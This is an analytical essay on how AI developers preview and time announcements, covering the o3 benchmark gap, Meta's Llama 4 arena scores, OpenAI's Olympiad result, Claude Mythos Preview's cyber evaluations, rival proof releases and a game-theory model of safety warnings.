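OpenAI demonstrated o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. The demonstration relied heavily on two benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them, Fortune reported, and o3 solved a little over 25%. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles that most people find easy but AI models had found very hard. Scores rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at OpenAI's invitation and called o3's result a genuine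 breakthrough in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Four months later, ARC Prize and Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the version that customers could use.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released version, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computing | 75.7% | 41% ("low" setting) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5% | 53% ("medium" setting) |

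The settings in the two columns don't match exactly, but the released model did much worse in every row. For the 87.5% score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six, using about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at $4,560 a puzzle, based on OpenAI's pricing for its o3-pro model. It estimated that a person would solve one for about $5.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that by April OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that it could also take in images, and that customers would get less computing power than the preview had used. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. It had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview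 without that training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between the two models' scores came from practice on similar puzzles and how much from computing power.

ARC Prize also tested the released model's "high" setting, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. The 82% would have been another true but misleading score, because the model tended to answer the easier puzzles first. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

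The FrontierMath gap has similar explanations. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI had been open about the computing. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen attributing the 25% in December to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model used a lot of computing while working on its answers. When the model was released, an OpenAI employee said the released version was built more for speed and everyday use, so its scores might differ.

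OpenAI was less open about its relationship with the benchmark. It had funded the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI got permission shortly before the o3 announcement and then made the partnership public, but it did not explain at that point what access OpenAI had to the problems or who owned them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. These facts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders would have wanted to know them when they judged the score.

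The demonstration greatly overstated what the released product could do. Anyone who planned for a model that scored 25% in the spring got one that scored 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. The demonstration was still a sound sign of where the technology was heading, and a forecaster who dismissed the December scores as a stunt would have made a worse mistake than one who believed them. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which lists record scores for comparison, the best model now gets 99% on ARC-AGI-1. It gets 96% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 scored under 3%.

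Whether OpenAI meant to mislead depends on what it planned to sell when it gave the demonstration, and there is no dated evidence of that. ARC Prize pointed out in December that the system was not yet economical, which was a strong hint to careful readers that customers would get something smaller.

### Meta's Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by a company called LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a standard formula, in which the chance that voters prefer a model with a lead of *d* points is

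1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, if one ignores ties.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, enough for second place. Meta had not released that version. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Willison wrote that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction saying he had missed the words about the experimental version. Willison writes about new models for a living, so most other readers probably missed them too.

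*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the version people could download ranked 32nd, but cautions that score differences between models are often marginal. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's broader index when it came out, which is respectable but lower than expected of a model Meta had presented as nearly the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then found that Meta had privately tested many more versions. The researchers sampled the site's match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unnamed models as Meta's, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The site let companies test as many versions as it had capacity for and did not require them to publish every score.

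Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points (the standard error). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

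LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. (The margins for the two different versions also overlap slightly.) LMArena put the boost from choosing the best of 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. By the formula above, 11 points would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to less than 52%.

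LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect from chance alone. Singh and colleagues' larger estimates came from a simulation and are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena says the gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. But LMArena also has an interest in defending its product, and it did agree to mark some scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

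LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone because it helps developers find their best model. This is true if the developer releases that model. Meta used the score from one version but released a different version, so even a perfectly accurate score would have misled people. It is unclear how much the 27 versions contributed, because Singh and colleagues could not see their scores.

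According to a Verge article in the AI Incident Database, Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the high-scoring one as optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the leaderboard's rules did not forbid customised versions.

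Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* covers the interview. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him, and he was leaving on bad terms. But Meta's own announcement shows that the company knew the score belonged to a different version.

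### OpenAI's Olympiad result

In July 2025, OpenAI announced International Mathematical Olympiad results from a model that it had no plans to sell soon. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said the model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools.

OpenAI had not entered the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists marked its model's answers for the company and had to agree on every score. Google DeepMind's Gemini got the same score, but the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its answers to the same standard as students' (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) adds that OpenAI decided to try the problems after seeing the model do well on related tasks. If the model had failed,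 OpenAI could have kept the result private.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* recalled the o3 gap and warned that nobody could properly check the new result until OpenAI released the model. But OpenAI published the proofs, so outsiders could check each step, though they had to trust OpenAI about the time limit and the number of attempts. Google's certified score on the same problems also made OpenAI's easier to believe.

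The result was sound, but a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems both models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one neither solved was rated 50. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest of similar difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already on sale, solved the hardest of the five when testers let it make repeated attempts and choose among them. It also earned substantial partial credit on two others.

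Epoch AI thought the real progress was in reliability. The experimental models had one chance to submit each proof, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps. This reliability is useful, but most people who read the headlines probably thought AI could now solve a new class of problem. The competition couldn't show whether it could, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder.

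OpenAI was unusually clear about what customers would get. Alexander Wei, a researcher on the project, wrote in a thread that Willison copied onto his blog that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". In a statement quoted in a comment on Redwood Research's blog, Altman said the same and added that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 but wanted to "set accurate expectations".

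Comparable ability reached the public just over four months later. In late November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems. In December, Google gave subscribers a Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that built on its gold-medal system, but did not say clearly whether the public version would do as well. Users may even have been able to get this ability from public models in July. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a gold-medal score from Gemini 2.5 Pro with only additional software to organise its work.

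Altman's warning also resembled a walk-down in that it lowered expectations for GPT-5 a few weeks before the launch, while the Olympiad result kept up interest in what OpenAI would do next. But the warning was accurate, and it made the preview much less misleading than the o3 demonstration. An honest company would have said the same thing, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI was managing expectations.

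### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said that it "demonstrates a leap" in finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and developing exploits (working attacks that use such weaknesses). Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, and gave it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The programme included up to $100 million in credit for using the model.

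Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Other critics suspected that Anthropic was building excitement before its share offering about a model that wasn't ready to sell. Both suspicions are reasonable, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to release is also a signal to customers and investors that it is very capable, and Anthropic did sell shares seven months later. But Altman runs one of Anthropic's closest competitors, few companies try to win business customers by calling their product dangerous, and Anthropic lost sales by holding the model back. Readers can't judge from any of these motives whether the claims were true.

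A model's test results can depend heavily on the choice of task. In an Anthropic test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a fully working exploit 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both rates, but people mostly repeated the 72%.

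The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

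The institute noted that its simulated networks had no defenders working to stop the attack, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site.

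Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so an outsider extending the trend would have expected a model this strong in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

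Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that this was partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's partners had a much stronger version. The stronger version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it. Confusion about versions made Anthropic's model look worse than it was, whereas in the Llama 4 case it had made Meta's look better.

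Epoch AI's estimate has a wide interval, though even the low end is three months ahead of trend. Part of the jump comes from a benchmark that Anthropic created and ran itself. But other large gains came from the institute's simulations and from two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the result doesn't depend only on Anthropic's claims.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. However, Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many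 of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

Curl, widely used software for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence that this setup finds issues" to a more advanced degree than the earlier tools. One heavily checked program isn't enough to judge the model, because there may have been little left to find. But the result suggests that earlier AI tools were already good at this work.

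Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. It also considered the model very capable at finding vulnerabilities, but said its lead there was unclear. The model may have helped defenders more by judging which weaknesses were serious and raising fewer false alarms. So Anthropic's preview was accurate about exploit development but is still unproven on finding vulnerabilities. The suspicion that the model wasn't ready also looks weak, since partners and a government institute were using it from the start.

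### Which previews held up

Meta's preview was the most misleading, because the company promoted the launch of one model with another model's score. The o3 demonstration exaggerated what customers would get four months later, but it gave a good idea of what AI would soon be able to do. The Olympiad result held up in full, but people drew broader conclusions from it than the problems could support. Mythos Preview's reputation for developing exploits held up in independent tests. That is the strongest result of the four, given how much Anthropic had claimed.

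A preview could mislead even when outsiders had tested the model. ARC Prize tested o3 before the demonstration, and LMArena's voters scored the experimental Maverick. The scores were accurate, but they were for versions the public didn't get. A preview is easier to judge if the developer says which version it tested, how much computing it used and whether customers will get the same version. OpenAI addressed the last point for the Olympiad model but not for o3.

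A true claim can also serve the company that makes it. Anthropic's warning gave software makers a reason to repair their products. It also gave investors reason to think Anthropic had an exceptional model, and governments reason to think they needed its cooperation. The independent tests made the warning more useful for all of these purposes. Benchmarks can't show whether Altman's charge was right, because it concerned Anthropic's motives for giving the warning.

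The results developers chose not to preview would be more revealing. In all four cases the developer was announcing a success, and a model that had failed at the Olympiad would probably never have made the news. Even if every preview is accurate, outsiders can expect too much when disappointing results stay inside the company. Developers do sometimes publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's 4.4% on the Firefox test, but they also choose which of those to publish.

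## When developers announce, and when they stay silent

Developers choose which results to publish and when. The timing is easier to study in their recent mathematics work, because a company can often name the day its system found a proof, and the date of the announcement is public. It also matters what the company did between those dates, but the length of the delay doesn't show whether it was checking the proof or waiting for a good moment to announce it.

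| Result | Found | Made public | Gap | What happened in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid equations, by two mathematicians using AI | August 15, 2026 | By September 8 | Up to 24 days | OpenAI found its own proof |
| Fluid equations, by OpenAI | September 5 | September 8 | 3 days | Computer checking, and talks with the two mathematicians |
| Unique Games Conjecture, by OpenAI | By September 23 | October 6 | At least 13 days | Outside advisers recommended release |
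| 3-SAT algorithm, by Anthropic | October 16 | October 26 | 10 days | Staff improved the write-up, and OpenAI announced a similar result |

These gaps are far shorter than the seven months OpenAI waited before releasing GPT-4. A company can make good use of an unreleased model internally, but it gains little from a secret proof, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first.

### Publishing in answer to a rival

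3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this hypothesis. According to the paper, an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

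OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's paper appeared on Hexagon, an online archive, late that evening in California, about five hours after Gizmodo covered OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026). The paper mentions OpenAI's result, so Anthropic knew about it by then. OpenAI's announcement probably determined which day Anthropic published, though Anthropic may have been almost ready anyway.

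Something similar happened on November 23 with VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that certain quantities cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof and OpenAI released one later the same day. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) puts the gap at about four hours.

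OpenAI published its proof four hours after Anthropic's, but it almost certainly had most of the work done before Anthropic published. The two proofs differ at key steps, and OpenAI's establishes a weaker bound. OpenAI also published a version that a computer could check, which takes time to prepare. It may have been holding back a finished proof or still checking one, and the four-hour gap is consistent with either.

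With the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a rival's news prompted the work itself. Whether their solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard rumours on September 1 that two of the problems had been solved. Encouraged by the rumours and a jump in its internal model's performance, it set the model to work on all the open problems. Its agents solved Navier–Stokes on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a computer check took another 17 hours. The agents used about 130 billion tokens (the units of text a model produces) on that problem, which would have cost about $6.5 million at the public price Willison uses.

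The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on the problem with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and made their breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI offered them a joint release that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts the pair had put into Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations.

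Whatever the truth about the drafts, OpenAI's own account shows that a rumour can be enough to make a rival act. Willison compares this to computer security, where the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy has pointed out that hearing a bug exists may now be enough to find it. A rival can set its agents to work on a problem as soon as it has reason to think somebody has solved it. This gives a developer a commercial reason to say nothing until it is ready to publish everything.

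Competition can therefore speed up an announcement or delay it. A developer gains by being first with a famous result, but loses if it explains a method that rivals can use. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying research papers to protect its competitive position. That delay would keep outsiders from learning about methods that might improve later models, and knowing about those methods would help a forecaster more than early news of one theorem.

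### Could the coincidences be chance?

The pairs of proofs attracted attention partly because they appeared together, but busy companies often make announcements at the same time by accident. Suppose a developer has two rivals, and each makes 25 notable announcements a year on random days. An average of 50 × 3 ÷ 365 = 0.41 rival announcements would fall on the day of a given launch or the day before or after, and the chance of at least one is about 34%. About a third of the developer's launches would therefore seem timed to a rival's news, even if nobody had planned it.

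It is easy to find a pattern in the timing of developers' announcements. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI announced its refutation on the day Anthropic announced its public filing to sell shares. The same week, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that Google had announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, before anyone could use it. One could read both announcements as attempts to draw attention away from Anthropic, but OpenAI had also been consulting outside experts about its release, and Google had launched another model only two weeks earlier.

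Chance is a worse explanation when two companies publish the same theorem within hours of each other. If each had picked a day at random from the same 30, their dates would have matched for one theorem 1 time in 30, and for both theorems 1 time in 900. These odds overstate the case against chance, because companies with similar models and the same famous problems to work on will tend to finish at about the same time. But similar progress would more easily explain releases in the same month than on the same evening, so a quick response to a rival is a better explanation for the timing.

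To find out whether developers habitually time launches to coincide with rivals' launches and funding rounds, a researcher would have to list every major launch by several developers and decide beforehand which rival events count. The researcher would then compare the number of coincidences with the number expected if launch dates were random. This would also require knowing when each model was ready, to distinguish a company that finished in March and waited for a rival's launch in May from one that finished in May.

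These cases provide little evidence that the timing of announcements is linked to fundraising. Anthropic released its VP ≠ VNP proof four days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them. OpenAI was raising private money that month and had a reason to show it was keeping up, but it would have had the same reason to reply to a rival in any month.

### When a warning tips off a rival

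If a developer warns the public about a dangerous capability it has discovered, defenders can repair their systems, but rivals may conclude that the developer is ahead and hurry to catch up. Ding (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

In the model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The laboratory is either advanced, with a valuable lead that a rival could still close, or not. The warning proves the danger but doesn't directly reveal which kind of laboratory sent it. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates. The following values are for illustration only:

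- *q* = 0.6 is the share of laboratories with such evidence that are advanced.
- *u* = 0.5 is how probable the rival must think it that the sender is advanced before accelerating is worthwhile.
- *b* = 1.5 is the laboratory's gain from warning, which includes the benefit of safer systems and any outside reward.
- *K_H* = 2 and *K_L* = 1 are the losses that the rival's acceleration causes to an advanced laboratory and to any other.
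- *C* = 5 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *C*.

If the rival never accelerated, the 30% of laboratories with a cost below 1.5 would all publish. Advanced laboratories would then send 60% of the warnings. This is above the rival's 50% threshold, so the rival would want to accelerate.

If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 1.5, so none would publish. The rival would realise that every warning came from a laboratory with no lead worth chasing, and would stop accelerating. The only stable outcome is in between, with the rival accelerating just often enough that half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. Ding's formula for this probability, when *q* is greater than *u* and the answer is below 1, is

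*x* = *b* ÷ [*K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) ÷ (*q* − *u*)]

= 1.5 ÷ [2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.1] = 1.5 ÷ 4 = 37.5%.

A laboratory publishes a warning when its cost of doing so is less than *b* minus the loss it expects from the rival. Advanced laboratories are therefore more likely to stay silent. They report (1.5 − 2 × 0.375) ÷ 5 = 15% of the hazards they find, while others report (1.5 − 1 × 0.375) ÷ 5 = 22.5%. Out of 1,000 hazards, advanced laboratories find 600 and issue 90 warnings, and the others find 400 and also issue 90. The public gets 180 warnings instead of the 300 it would get if no rival were listening.

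Rewarding laboratories for warnings also leads rivals to accelerate more often. If a subsidy raises *b* from 1.5 to 2, the public gets 240 warnings per 1,000 hazards, but the rival accelerates after half of them, which raises the number of accelerations from about 68 to 120. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so someone who studied only the published warnings could miss this increase.

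Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident overall if the laboratory's only reward for publishing them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. Without that reward, the laboratory would not accept the cost of publishing and the loss from a faster rival. If there are other rewards, such as publicity, warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk, because the laboratory might publish one that does more harm than good.

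#### What the result depends on

Advanced laboratories report less often because they lose more when the rival accelerates. If every laboratory lost 1, both groups would report 10% of hazards, and the rival would accelerate after every warning. A company with a narrow lead could plausibly lose more than others. But if the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and an advanced laboratory would have more reason to report.

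The rival also accelerates only because *q* is above *u*. If half of the laboratories with evidence were advanced, the rival would never accelerate, and both groups would report 30% of hazards. If 70% were advanced, the rival would accelerate after about 55% of warnings. Nobody has measured *q* or *u* for real developers, so the model is more useful for explaining how a warning might backfire than for predicting how often that will happen.

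The assumed pattern of costs matters less, because Ding shows that advanced laboratories still report less under many other patterns. The exact 50% share, however, depends on the rival having a single threshold. If rivals had different costs of accelerating, a larger subsidy would raise the share somewhat.

The model leaves out two features of the real cases. A laboratory in the model can't invent or exaggerate a danger, so it can't be used to test Altman's charge that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was "fear-based marketing". Real warnings also often contain direct news about capability, as Anthropic's did when it published Mythos Preview's scores. OpenAI's September 1 announcement about GPT-6 Astra, which came 25 days after the company's preliminary evidence of August 7, was similar. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026),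 OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that it would soon release Astra broadly. Rivals hardly needed to infer that OpenAI had made progress.

Ding writes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI expanded its restricted cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards, but that programme had begun in February. The Navier–Stokes episode is better evidence that a developer will respond to a rival's progress, although it began with a rumour about mathematics and OpenAI's response posed no obvious danger.

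A private channel can reduce the problem. Suppose a laboratory can also report to defenders in confidence, for a slightly smaller gain of 1.3 because fewer defenders hear about the danger. In the model, the rival then accelerates after only 10% of public warnings, and advanced laboratories report 26% of their hazards, publicly or privately, up from 15%. Outsiders without access to the private channel would still miss some of the most important findings.

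### Checking and explaining a result

Some delays have ordinary causes. Computer checking takes time, but it took only 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes result, which suggests that it may now add a day or so rather than weeks. Making a proof understandable takes longer. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games conjecture on October 6 with 371 other results, on the recommendation of an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, as saying that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

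Anthropic's ten days on the 3-SAT paper look more reasonable after that, since its staff spent at least some of them improving the presentation. Even so, Hexagon labels the text as mostly AI-generated and says humans understand only parts of it. OpenAI changed its process for the October 26 results and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the work. These experts recommended a different way of releasing each result. A company that lets outsiders influence the release date has less freedom to choose one that suits its publicity.

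### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. To work on security and alignment, the company had also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* (2026) that Anthropic was taking such steps unilaterally.

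Safety is a credible reason for the pause, because Anthropic loses sales by holding back a better model. Unlike a company that stays silent, Anthropic also gave a condition for ending the pause.

But Anthropic will decide when its filters are good enough, and it can keep using new models internally until then. The pause will therefore lengthen its private lead, whatever the motive. It also gives investors and rivals a reason to suspect the next AI model is powerful, much as a warning does in Ding's model.

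The timing is also suspicious. Amodei announced the pause 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading and six days after Mills's article about employees' fears. Anthropic might have held back bad news until investors had paid for their shares, reacted to the article, or finished making its decision that week. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training, but choosing between these explanations would require a dated record of the decision.

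### The cryptography findings

The most serious case of silence in late 2026 concerned weaknesses in some of the widely used cryptography that protects the internet. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

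The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines". Publishing the methods would obviously be dangerous, since attackers could use them before banks and messaging services had replaced the vulnerable codes. Publishing the dates is less obviously dangerous. They might help an attacker work out which generation of models was strong enough, but they would also show how long the companies and the government knew before anyone else.

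Anthropic had been more open about cryptography in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on a cryptography blog, explains that nobody had deployed HAWK, though it was fairly far along in evaluation for a future standard. Anthropic thus published when the danger was low and withheld when it was high, as one would expect of a company that keeps secrets for safety. A company mainly interested in looking impressive would have had more to gain from publishing the December findings in detail.

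The companies' own plans also support what they told the public. They brought forward the replacement of their vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This takes money and staff time, so it is better evidence than another warning that they believe the weaknesses are real. They also gave themselves months to do it, which fits their claim that there is no immediate danger.

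Outsiders still got conflicting accounts that week. On December 2, the government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and referred to the discoveries. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed such reports. The joint statement announced no pause and defended the research as a way to give defenders time. Both sides might be describing the same conversation if the agency asked for limits that it would not call a pause.

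*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated to calm fears about encryption after conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. So the joint statement was meant to change what people expected, and the companies benefited from calmer markets. The statement may still have been accurate. The government also had a part in the timing, so outsiders can't treat the silence before December as the companies' choice alone.

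The companies have not said when each model made its discovery. If they withheld the dates for safety, that reason will weaken as the rest of the internet replaces the vulnerable codes. They should then be willing to publish the dates, and whether they do will help show if safety was the reason.

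## What managed expectations do to forecasters

Forecasters can correct for a developer that shades its statements if they know by how much. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, always forecasts 10 points less than it privately expects, anyone who has followed a few of its launches will add 10 and lose no information. Forecasters are worse off when they can't tell whether to add 10, add 20 or leave the number alone.

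### Why uncertainty about the bias does the harm

Suppose a forecaster expects a coming model to score about 65 on a benchmark, with a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) around that estimate. Its standard deviation, or spread, is σ₀. The developer then makes a statement that equals the true score plus a bias plus random noise. The noise has a spread of σₛ, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the bias has a spread of σ_b. If all of these are normal and the bias doesn't depend on how capable the model is, the variance (the square of the spread) of the forecaster's new estimate is

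1 ÷ [1/σ₀² + 1/(σₛ² + σ_b²)].

Uncertainty about the bias enters the formula exactly as extra noise would. The average bias drops out because the forecaster subtracts it before using the statement.

Let σ₀ be 12 points and σₛ be 5. If the forecaster knows the bias exactly, the variance is 1 ÷ (1/144 + 1/25) = 21.3, which is a spread of 4.6 points. If σ_b is 10, the variance is 1 ÷ (1/144 + 1/125) = 66.9, which is a spread of 8.2 points. The developer's statement reduces the forecaster's uncertainty by 7.4 points in the first case but only 3.8 in the second.

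Forecasters also move their forecasts less when they are unsure how much a developer understates. Say Tarn forecasts a score of 70, and a forecaster thinks it understates by 10 on average, so the corrected figure is 80. A forecaster who is sure of the 10 gives this figure a weight of 144 ÷ (144 + 25) = 85% and ends up at 78. One who is unsure gives it 144 ÷ (144 + 125) = 54% and ends up at 73. If the model does score 80, the first forecaster will be 2 points too low and the second 7, even though both heard the same statement and reasoned correctly.

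More statements from Tarn hardly help, because they all share the same bias. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the spread from 8.2 to 7.7. Past results help much more, because each launch lets the forecaster compare what Tarn said with what it delivered. Four launches with the same bias, measured on the same scale, would reduce the spread to 5.0. AI developers rarely leave such a record, but listed companies do, which is probably how their investors learned to treat the top of a guidance range as the real forecast.

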